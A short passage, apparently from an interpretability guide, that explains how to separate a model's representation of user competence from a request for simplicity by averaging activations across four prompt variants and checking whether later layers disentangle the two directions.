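A better way to separate competence from simplicity is to vary them independently in the prompts. The researcher could write four versions of each prompt, in which either a professor or someone who left school at fourteen asks for either a simple or a technical answer. The competence direction is then the average activation for the two professor versions minus the average for the other two, so the request for simplicity cancels out. If this direction still nearly matches the one for simplicity, the model probably stores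 the two together at that layer, and no edit along that direction can remove one and keep the other. A later layer may separate them, as happened with the two kinds of agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied. If none does, the researcher can only report their combined effect.
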